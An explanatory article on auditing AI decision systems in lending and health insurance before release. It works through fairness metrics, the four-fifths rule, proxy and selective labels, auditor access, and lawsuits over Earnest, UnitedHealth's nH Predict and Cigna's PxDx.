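# Auditing AI decision systems before release for harms that standard evaluations miss

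## How decision systems are built, tested and audited

Banks, insurers, employers and trading firms use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people and money, or to guide the staff who make them. Developers test the models behind these decisions before release, mostly by checking how often a model's predictions match past outcomes. A model can do well on such a test and still lead an organisation to refuse loans to people who would have repaid, deny treatment that a policy covers, or lose large sums in a market unlike the one in the test data. A pre-deployment audit examines the system against stated criteria before anyone's loan, treatment or money depends on it.

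### From data to appeal

A decision system consists of the input data, a model, a cut-off or other rule applied to the model's output, any human review, the decision and the appeal. In lending, a model uses an applicant's credit history to estimate the probability of repayment. The lender approves everyone above a chosen probability, a loan officer reviews borderline files, and a refused applicant can ask for reconsideration. In prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it, software compares a doctor's request with the coverage criteria, a nurse or physician reviews doubtful requests, and the patient can appeal a refusal. On a trading desk, a model forecasts a price, a rule turns the forecast into an order and sets its size, and a risk manager can block the order. The closest equivalent to an appeal is asking the exchange to cancel a trade.

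People choose the cut-off, often on commercial grounds. Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $4,000 on one that goes bad. If an applicant repays with probability p, the expected gain from approval is 1,000p − 4,000(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 0.8. The lender therefore refuses applicants with a 75% chance of repaying. If the loss on a bad loan were $2,000, the break-even point would fall to about 0.67, and the lender would approve the same applicants without any change to the model.

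Testing the model alone covers little of a deployed decision system. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that a deployed system often contains several models connected to data collection, other software and later decisions, and that failures can start in any of these parts or where they meet. Model tests also miss the effect of human review. If loan officers overrule the model in some cases, for example, those applicants receive decisions that differ from its outputs.

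### How developers test a model

Standard evaluation means scoring a model before release on past data that the developers kept out of training, or on a public benchmark. A lender with records of 10,000 past loans might fit the model to 8,000 of them, run it on the remaining 2,000 and count the correct predictions. The lender tests on held-out loans because a sufficiently flexible model could memorise all 8,000 training outcomes, and a perfect score on those would not show how well it predicts outcomes for new applicants.

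A benchmark is a fixed test set that many developers reuse to compare results, usually as a single score. Its coverage depends on what its builders thought of in advance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known, predefined risks. In 79% the main or only measure was a pass/fail rate, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity. Many of these benchmarks concern things like toxic text and attempts to get round a chatbot's safeguards, so the percentages do not carry over to credit models. But a pass/fail score for a credit model would also count a trivial error the same as a ruinous one.

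Developers can also design a system to do well in tests rather than in use. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Even when developers don't game the test, results on past data can mislead, because conditions change and because a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### An example with two groups

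A lender receives 1,000 loan applications, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. If someone knew which applicants would repay, they could sort them into four categories: those who would repay and get the loan (a), those who would repay but don't get it (b), those who would default and get the loan (c), and those who would default and don't get it (d). Three rates can be calculated from these categories.

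- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).
- The wrongful-denial rate, the share of good borrowers whom the lender turns away, is b / (a + b).
- The wrongful-approval rate, the share of bad risks whom the lender accepts, is c / (c + d).

In group A, the lender denies 32 of the 640 people who would repay and approves 16 of the 160 who would not. In group B, it denies 36 of the 120 who would repay and approves 16 of the 80 who would not.

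| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (a) | 608 | 84 | 692 |
| Would repay, denied (b) | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| Would default, approved (c) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Would default, denied (d) | 144 | 64 | 208 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 74% | 90% |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 5% | 30% | 8.9% |
| Wrongful-approval rate | 10% | 20% | 13.3% |
| Approval rate | 78% | 50% | 72.4% |

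Overall accuracy is an average weighted by group size: 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 90%. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but receives more than half of the wrongful denials. A creditworthy applicant has a 5% chance of being refused in group A and a 30% chance in group B. A lender who looked only at the 90% would miss this difference and be fairly content, since approving everybody would have been right 76% of the time.

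The wrongful-approval rate is also higher in group B, so the system is worse at distinguishing good risks from bad ones in that group, not simply stricter. A lower cut-off for group B would reduce wrongful denials but increase wrongful approvals further. To reduce both, the lender would need better information about those applicants.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Two main theories of US discrimination law could apply to such a gap. In employment law, as National Law Review explains, disparate treatment means that an employer intentionally treats someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, and it can be unlawful even if nobody intended the result. The Supreme Court adopted the disparate impact principle for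 employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971.

The usual first measurement comes from hiring guidelines adopted by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies (EEOC, 1978). The examiner calculates the share of applicants selected from each group, then divides every other group's rate by the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. In the loan example, the ratio is 50/78, or 64%. The guidelines cover employment, not credit, so the 80% threshold is only a benchmark for a lender.

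Even in hiring, the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb and not a legal definition, according to EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines. If an employer hires three of 20 men and one of 10 women, the ratio is 67%, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have reversed the gap. The ratio can also hide a disparity. Suppose an arrest-record check rules out 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, which gives a ratio of 94%, well above four-fifths. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be ruled out, and with a large enough sample the agencies would treat that as adverse impact. In the loan example, chance is not a plausible explanation, because the gap of 28 percentage points is about eight times its standard error.

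The ratio also does not measure wrongful denial. A lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would accept 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The ratio would be 75%, which fails the rule, even though no one was wrongly denied. If the original lender gave loans to 25 of the 100 refused applicants in group B, chosen at random, the ratio would rise to just over 80%, which passes. But the expected wrongful-denial rate in group B would still be 22.5%, four and a half times the rate in group A. An auditor who computes only one of these figures can miss a problem or report one that does not exist.

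The EEOC first applies the ratio to the total selection process, the combined effect of every step up to the final decision. This fits the idea of a decision system well, but if a later step offsets a harmful one, the agencies will usually not examine the steps separately. The guidelines also require employers to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when the options are about equally valid. In lending, the corresponding term is "less discriminatory alternative", which means another model that serves the business purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

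Federal agencies moved away from disparate impact during 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a change to the main federal rule on credit discrimination that removed the "effects test" and stated that the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act still allows such claims over home loans, as do some state laws. The lender in the example might therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over mortgages but not over car loans.

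The Justice Department concluded in June that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional. By October, a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute behind the guidelines, has not changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue under it, as National Law Review noted in July.

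### Proxy variables

A lender cannot solve the problem by deleting the protected trait from the data, because other inputs, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, can carry information about it. These inputs are called proxy variables. Suppose 150 of the 200 applicants in group B live in one district, along with 80 of the 800 in group A. An applicant from that district has a 65% chance (150/230) of belonging to group B, compared with 20% for applicants overall. If the model gives lower scores to applicants from that district, it lowers the scores of three quarters of group B but only a tenth of group A.

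The information can also enter a model through the past decisions that developers train it on. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine a recruiter who favours smartly dressed candidates and gives dress more weight for women. Although nobody records how the candidates dressed, a model trained on the recruiter's choices will probably still learn the pattern through inputs correlated with gender.

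An auditor can look for proxies by trying to predict the protected trait from the model's inputs. Finding one is not conclusive by itself, because an input such as income may differ between groups and also help predict whether a person can repay. The auditor also has to determine how much the input improves the repayment prediction and whether the lender could get nearly the same benefit from a different input, which is harder.

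### What makes an examination an audit

Evaluation produces a measurement, such as 90% accuracy or a ratio of 64%. Somebody still has to decide whether that is good enough and what happens if it is not. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. In practice, an audit needs a stated criterion, an examiner responsible for the finding, and a consequence if the system falls short.

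The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why examiners have to choose a fairness criterion before they see the results. ProPublica argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its false-positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk in each group. (The loan example does badly by either measure. Of the approved applicants, 97% in group A would repay, compared with 84% in group B.) Vadlamani and colleagues observe that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data if nobody has specified what fairness requires. An examiner who chooses afterwards can pick a criterion that the system meets.

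Established audit regimes also specify who may conduct an audit. In US aviation certification, for example, third-party auditors must complete training in a specified quality-management standard. AI auditing has few such requirements so far. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at whole AI systems, found shortcomings in auditors' independence and in adherence to a common standard. In more than two thirds of the audits, several parties shared responsibility for the evaluation, and the criteria varied widely. Many of the audits seem closer to evaluations than to audits in the accounting sense.

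A regulator can keep a product that fails an audit off the market. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before sale. When a company audits itself, failure has only the consequences its managers agreed to in advance, if any.

### Who audits, and what they can see

Auditors differ in who employs them and in how much of the system they can inspect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes the main kinds of access. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access extends to the model's inner workings, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Grey-box access, in common usage, is partial access to those inner workings. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such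 as code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Vadlamani and colleagues match auditors to access roughly as follows.

| Auditor | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | White-box | Examines training data and development; runs safety tests |
| Hired third party | Grey-box | Reviews documents and test methods; runs tests under controlled access |
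| Regulator | Grey-box or white-box | Checks legal compliance; reviews documents and logs |
| Outside researcher or civil-society group | Black-box | Submits test inputs and looks for bias or unsafe outputs |

Internal teams see the most, but they also have the clearest conflict of interest because they are exposing their own employer's weaknesses. Hiring an outside firm reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, since the company being audited pays the firm. Some writers call such a firm a "third party", but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor and uses "third party" only for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards that include disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between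 industry and auditing, and the auditor's freedom to choose the measures. The proposal concerns developers of the most advanced AI models, but a consultant auditing a lender's system faces the same pressures.

A third party's access also varies considerably. During a certification it may have authority to request internal records; otherwise, as *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) notes, it may see no more than an ordinary customer. Outside researchers generally have only a customer's access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Journalists, academics and non-profit groups have nonetheless exposed serious weaknesses in AI systems, although their work does not conventionally count as auditing.

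Finding the 30% wrongful-denial rate in the loan example would require the final decisions, each applicant's group and some evidence of who would have repaid. An outside researcher has none of these. The researcher can run a paired test, submitting two applications that differ in one feature and comparing the decisions. This may reveal unequal treatment, but it won't show how many good borrowers the lender turns away. The model's weights would not be enough either, because they don't show what the loan officers did with its scores. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that sells audits, ask whether an auditor could approve a system from its outputs alone when people may have altered the results afterwards. For a lender or an insurer the answer is surely no, and the auditor also needs the reviewers' decisions and the appeal files.

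## Court and enforcement cases in lending and health insurance

Much of the public evidence about harmful decisions in lending and health insurance comes from lawsuits and government investigations. Lawyers and regulators can demand internal documents that outside researchers never see, but their cases often fail to establish the facts. When a company settles with a regulator, no judge decides whether the allegations were true. A judge who lets a lawsuit proceed has usually decided only that the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. None of the cases described here has gone to trial.

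### Earnest and student loans

In July 2025 the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025), Earnest's lending model used the Cohort Default Rate, the average loan default rate for a particular school. The office alleged that this variable was more likely to count against Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, and so produced a disparate impact in approval rates and loan terms for one product.

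An accuracy test would probably favour including a school's default rate in a lending model. If former students of one school default more often, removing the variable would lower the model's score on held-out loans. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants in every racial group when it ignores their school, and using the school default rate cuts approvals to 50% for applicants from schools with many defaults. If 40% of Black applicants and 15% of White applicants attended those schools, the lender approves 68% of Black applicants (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80%) and 75.5% of White applicants. The ratio is 90%, which passes the four-fifths rule. An examiner who ran the model with and without the variable would see that it created the whole gap.

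The office also objected to a "Knockout Rule" that automatically denied applications based on immigration status. An auditor could find such a rule almost immediately by reading the lender's decision rules or running a paired test that varies only immigration status. A test of the model's predictions would miss it because the rule operates outside the model, and repayment records would not reveal it because the lender has none for the applicants it refused.

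Another allegation was that Earnest trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". If developers score such a model by how often it agrees with past underwriters, it does well by reproducing the underwriters' biases, like the model in the earlier example that learned a recruiter's preference for smart dress.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact. The announcement does not describe any other testing, the size of the racial gap, the number of applicants affected or what prompted the office to act. Applicants could hardly have discovered the problem themselves, especially if Earnest gave them inaccurate reasons for their denials, as the office alleged. The settlement requires Earnest to stop using the school default rate and the immigration rule, so there is little doubt that both existed. No court ruled on the allegations,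 and it remains unproved how much harm the two practices did and whether they were illegal.

Earnest must also set up a governance structure for its use of AI, maintain written policies and report regularly to the attorney general. Dropping the two inputs deals with the known problems, but another proxy variable could replace the school default rate. To catch all the alleged faults before release, an examiner would have needed to run complete applications through the whole process, compare approvals and loan terms by race, repeat the comparison with each suspect variable removed, and check the denial letters against the real reasons for denial. If the lender did not record race, the examiner would have had to estimate it, for instance from surnames and addresses.

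Massachusetts relied on both state and federal law, so the federal retreat from disparate impact in 2026 would not by itself prevent a similar case.

### nH Predict and UnitedHealth

A class action that began in Minnesota's federal court in late 2023, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older people. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a program built by its subsidiary naviHealth, to deny payment for post-acute care (the rehabilitation and nursing that many patients need after a hospital stay). Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, a newsletter article critical of the insurers, that nH Predict compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need.

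Lokken, a 91-year-old man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that he was done, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show the fractures, that it did not cover the services he received after the denial, and that appeals were submitted on his behalf. It denies most of the other allegations or says it lacks the knowledge to respond to them.

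The pressure on staff may matter as much as the model. Potter, citing the health news outlet STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day projection, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across a caseload, 100 patients with 20-day projections could exceed them by a combined 20 days, and one patient who needed twice the projected stay would use all 20.

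An accuracy test of nH Predict would not measure harm from the way its projections are used. A model could be right on average even if half the patients needed more days than it projected. That does little harm if clinicians freely extend stays, but a strict target turns the estimate into a limit. The model may also predict the wrong quantity. If the database records how long earlier patients stayed, the projections partly reflect when insurers stopped paying rather than how long those patients needed care. Length of stay would then be a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the one that matters.

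UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, describes the tool as a guide for telling providers and families what care a patient may need. The spokesperson says coverage decisions follow the government's Medicare criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

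An experiment could test the claim that the projection is only a guide for families. The insurer would give reviewers copies of the same patient files with different projections, such as 15 days or 25, and compare the dates on which they ended coverage. If the claim is true, the dates should not differ between copies. The result would mean little unless the reviewers worked under their usual targets.

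The lawsuit may eventually reveal how UnitedHealth tested nH Predict before using it. A magistrate judge's *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce documents about its internal AI Review Board's review of nH Predict, and records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who make post-acute care recommendations. It can withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs therefore have extensive outside-the-box access but no white-box access, so they may learn a lot about incentives but can't rerun the tool on patients' files.

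Even a verdict might not establish how many denials were wrong. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. He let the claims that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and its implied duty of good faith go forward. Those claims depend on whether the company followed its plan documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A patient could presumably win by showing that software made the decision, even if a doctor would have reached the same one.

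One proposed measure of damages doesn't depend on the number of wrongful denials either. It is the extra amount customers paid for a review process they allegedly did not get (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). In September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence against this theory of damages under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

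### PxDx and Cigna

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", appears to be much simpler than nH Predict. Cigna says in the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that the process speeds up approval of covered services and picks out claims that lack the diagnosis codes or other criteria its coverage policies require. Medical directors then review those claims and can approve the denials. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

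The plaintiffs call the doctors' review a rubber stamp. Citing a March 2023 ProPublica investigation, they allege that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening the patient's file. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and argues that its doctors could work efficiently because the coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence.

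PxDx could get a perfect score on a conventional test. The software has to detect whether the codes on a claim match those in a policy, which a developer can check on any batch of old claims. It is harder to find out how often a mismatch means the patient did not need the treatment, and how often it means the doctor's office entered the wrong code. An examiner would have to draw a random sample of mismatched claims, obtain the medical records and ask independent doctors to judge each case.

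The examiner could also mix in claims with known coding mistakes to see whether the medical directors catch them. Giving the directors more time might not help, because Cigna says they review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", but does not mention the patient's chart.

The case also shows how hard it can be to link a denial to a particular system. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that PxDx had never reviewed the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and that there were no such letters for these three. The plaintiffs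 had no evidence to the contrary. Cigna denied their claims through some other process, and may still have been wrong to do so.

A fourth plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, says he learned about PxDx only from the ProPublica article, about five years after Cigna denied his claim. An auditor would want a log of every rule, model and person that contributed to each decision, so that nobody has to work out from letters how a decision was made.

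Drozd dismissed the claim that Cigna owed the plaintiffs benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, Courthouse News reported. He let three of them pursue a claim that Cigna breached its duties to plan members, reasoning that it would conflict with the plan's plain language if a medical director merely "pushes the button". As in the UnitedHealth case, the surviving dispute is mostly about who made the decision rather than whether each patient needed the treatment.

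Under the schedules set or proposed in 2026, none of these suits will reach a ruling on class certification before March 2027. In that ruling, a judge decides whether the named plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota set the dates for Lokken in May in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), but on September 1 it extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to others (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana, another Medicare Advantage insurer that naviHealth served, faces a similar suit, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky set the dates for it in an *Order* (2026). The Cigna filing date comes from the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) and needed the judge's approval. A parallel suit over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is in a Connecticut court.

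| Suit | System | Plaintiffs' motion for class certification | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken v. UnitedHealth | nH Predict | Due December 31, 2026, unless the parties' new dates replace it | Ready about December 6, 2027, on the May schedule |
| Barrows v. Humana | nH Predict | Due October 15, 2026; Humana's response due January 13, 2027 | No date yet |
| Kisting-Leung v. Cigna | PxDx | Proposed for October 29, 2026 | November 30, 2027 |

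### What appeals reveal about the error rate

Social media posts about the UnitedHealth case often mention a "90% error rate", a number that comes from the complaint. As Potter explains, the plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The appeals provide no direct information about the other 99,800 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

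Let u be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then 0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × u. If u is 10%, the result is 10.2%, and if u is 50%, it is 50.1%. The result depends almost entirely on the people who did not appeal, and it reaches 90% only if their cases were as strong as those of the people who did. That seems doubtful, since patients with good evidence have more reason to appeal. But a very ill patient with a strong case may be the least able to fight an insurer.

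Industry-wide numbers narrow the range only a little. Potter cites 2023 figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, that cover prior authorization at all Medicare Advantage insurers, whether or not they used AI. The insurers denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. The table uses exactly 12% and 80%.

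| | nH Predict complaint | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 0.2% | 12% |
| Appeals won | 90% | 80% |
| Lowest possible share of denials that were wrong | 0.18% | 9.6% |
| Highest possible share | 99.98% | 97.6% |

Even the lower bound of 9.6% amounts to about 307,000 reversed denials in one year. The industry-wide appeal rate is 60 times the 0.2% in the complaint, so it would be worth checking how the plaintiffs arrived at that figure.

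These bounds treat every successful appeal as proof that the denial was wrong and every failed appeal as proof that it was right, but neither is certain. Cigna, for example, says that its medical directors will overturn a denial if the appeal includes information showing that the treatment was necessary. The first reviewer may then have applied the policy correctly to an incomplete file. The patient met the criteria and was still refused, but an auditor would recommend that the insurer ask for missing records before denying a claim, since changing the software's cut-off would do little.

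The term "error rate" is also ambiguous. The 90% in the complaint is a share of appealed denials and doesn't cover approvals. In the earlier loan example, 25% of the lender's denials were wrong (68 of 276), but only 10% of all its decisions were. It turned away 8.9% of the people who would have repaid. An organisation that approves most requests can have a low overall error rate even if nearly all its denials are wrong. Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023. If 97.6% of the 3.2 million denials had been wrong and every approval right, about 94% of all decisions would still have been correct.

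Lawsuits cannot show how common wrongful denials are, because their named plaintiffs are people who noticed a problem and found a lawyer. By reviewing 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials, independent doctors could estimate the share that were mistakes to within about five percentage points. An insurer could make a similar estimate before releasing a new process by running it on past requests and having doctors review a random sample of those it would have denied.

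### Whether software changed the decisions

Insurers wrongly denied some claims long before they had these tools, so determining whether nH Predict made things worse would require knowing what UnitedHealth's reviewers would have decided without it. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is in *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on how Medicare Advantage insurers have denied access to post-acute care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites the report as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019.

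This is stronger evidence than any one patient's story because it covers the company's post-acute claims as a whole. But it does not isolate the software's effect, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's services at the same time and may also have changed staff training and incentives. The magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents going back to 2017 partly so that the plaintiffs could look for such changes. A higher denial rate also does not necessarily mean more wrongful denials, since reviewers before 2019 may have approved many stays that Medicare's criteria did not cover. And because nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, it would do more to explain when coverage ends than a rise in refusals before a stay begins.

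Comparing denial rates across types of facility would help show whether nH Predict increased denials. According to a declaration that UnitedHealth filed, naviHealth does not use the tool for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals, which leaves skilled nursing facilities as the setting in dispute. The tool would be a more likely cause if denials rose much faster in nursing facilities than in the other two, and a company-wide policy would be more likely if they rose equally in all three. The plaintiffs asked for documents about all three, but the judge limited them to nursing facilities because policies at places that don't use the tool are not relevant to the contract claims. That limit makes sense in a contract dispute, but it also withholds documents about the comparison group.

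An insurer can collect much better evidence before release. It can have one group of reviewers decide a set of requests with the tool's output and another group decide the same requests without it, then compare both sets of decisions with those of independent doctors. This comparison gets harder after launch, once most reviewers have learned to work with the tool.

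## Why past data cannot reveal some harms

Insurers can test a new system on years of old claims, and lenders can use years of old loans. These records can be large and accurate and still contain no trace of a harm. They may record the wrong outcome, and they lack outcomes for the people an organisation refused. Fairness criteria can contradict one another. A model can change the behaviour it predicts, and several firms can make the same mistakes about the same people. The conflict between fairness criteria is a mathematical limit that no amount of data would remove. Better data could fix the other four problems, but somebody has to collect it, sometimes by making decisions that the organisation would rather avoid.

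### Proxy labels

A proxy label, such as length of stay used in place of medical need, can cause harm even when a model predicts it accurately. Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients in group A but only $1,500 on patients in group B, who have more trouble getting care. A model that predicts cost perfectly will predict $6,000 for both a patient in group A with three illnesses and a patient in group B with four. If a clinic offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, patients in group B have to be sicker to qualify.

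In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found this pattern in a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Unusually, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later costs and health records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

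The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers attribute this lower spending to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust in medical care.

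An accuracy test compares the score with later costs. It can find that average costs at each score are the same in both groups, as they roughly were here. The harm is a difference between the groups in the average number of illnesses at each score, which nobody can calculate from billing totals alone.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

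| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer comparing the models on total cost would rank the illness model last, even though it found the most illness and nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

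The study also reports that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses to replace healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it. A real model has to predict illness, so the label experiment better indicates what a developer could achieve.

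The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum, the UnitedHealth company behind the algorithm, still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, along with the doctor's expertise. This objection is reasonable for the patients whom doctors reviewed, though Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors corrected only a small part of the gap. The objection is weaker for patients above the 97th percentile, who were identified automatically by their scores.

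The best remedy is to choose a label closer to the purpose of the decision and check it against a second measure. Illness counts can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because they receive fewer diagnoses. The researchers therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure, and Black patients were sicker on those measures too. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that purely observational data cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels, and that finding out may take a dedicated experiment.

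Documentation would at least show an auditor where to look. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset builders to explain how they generated each label and to identify labels with a high risk of bias. It gives health-care cost as an example of a proxy for need.

### Selective labels

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term "selective labels" for data in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that person. Similarly, a lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

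Suppose a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 5,400 of them repay. If 20% of the other 4,000 would have defaulted, the lender wrongly denied 3,200 people. If 90% would have defaulted, it wrongly denied 400. The loan records are identical in both cases, so any test on approved loans gives the same result. If q is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, then

wrongful-denial rate = 4,000q / (5,400 + 4,000q).

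The rate is 37% when q is 0.8 and 7% when q is 0.1. Without further information, the lender can say only that the rate lies between 0% and 43%.

Without repayment data for denied applicants, a lender may also be unable to compare wrongful-denial rates between groups. In the earlier two-group example, the true rates were 5% in group A and 30% in group B. From the approved loans, the lender could establish only that the rate was at most 22% in group A and at most 54% in group B, so it could not tell which group's rate was higher. The lender could calculate the approval rates, 78% and 50%, without repayment data, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that analysts can estimate gaps in approval rates directly. That may encourage auditors to rely on the four-fifths ratio even when they are mainly concerned about wrongful denials.

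#### Testing a more lenient model

The missing outcomes also make it easier to justify a stricter model than a more lenient one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working as a graduate student with a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. When the model rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed whether the model or the officer was right, but there was no such record when the model would have approved an applicant whom the officer had refused.

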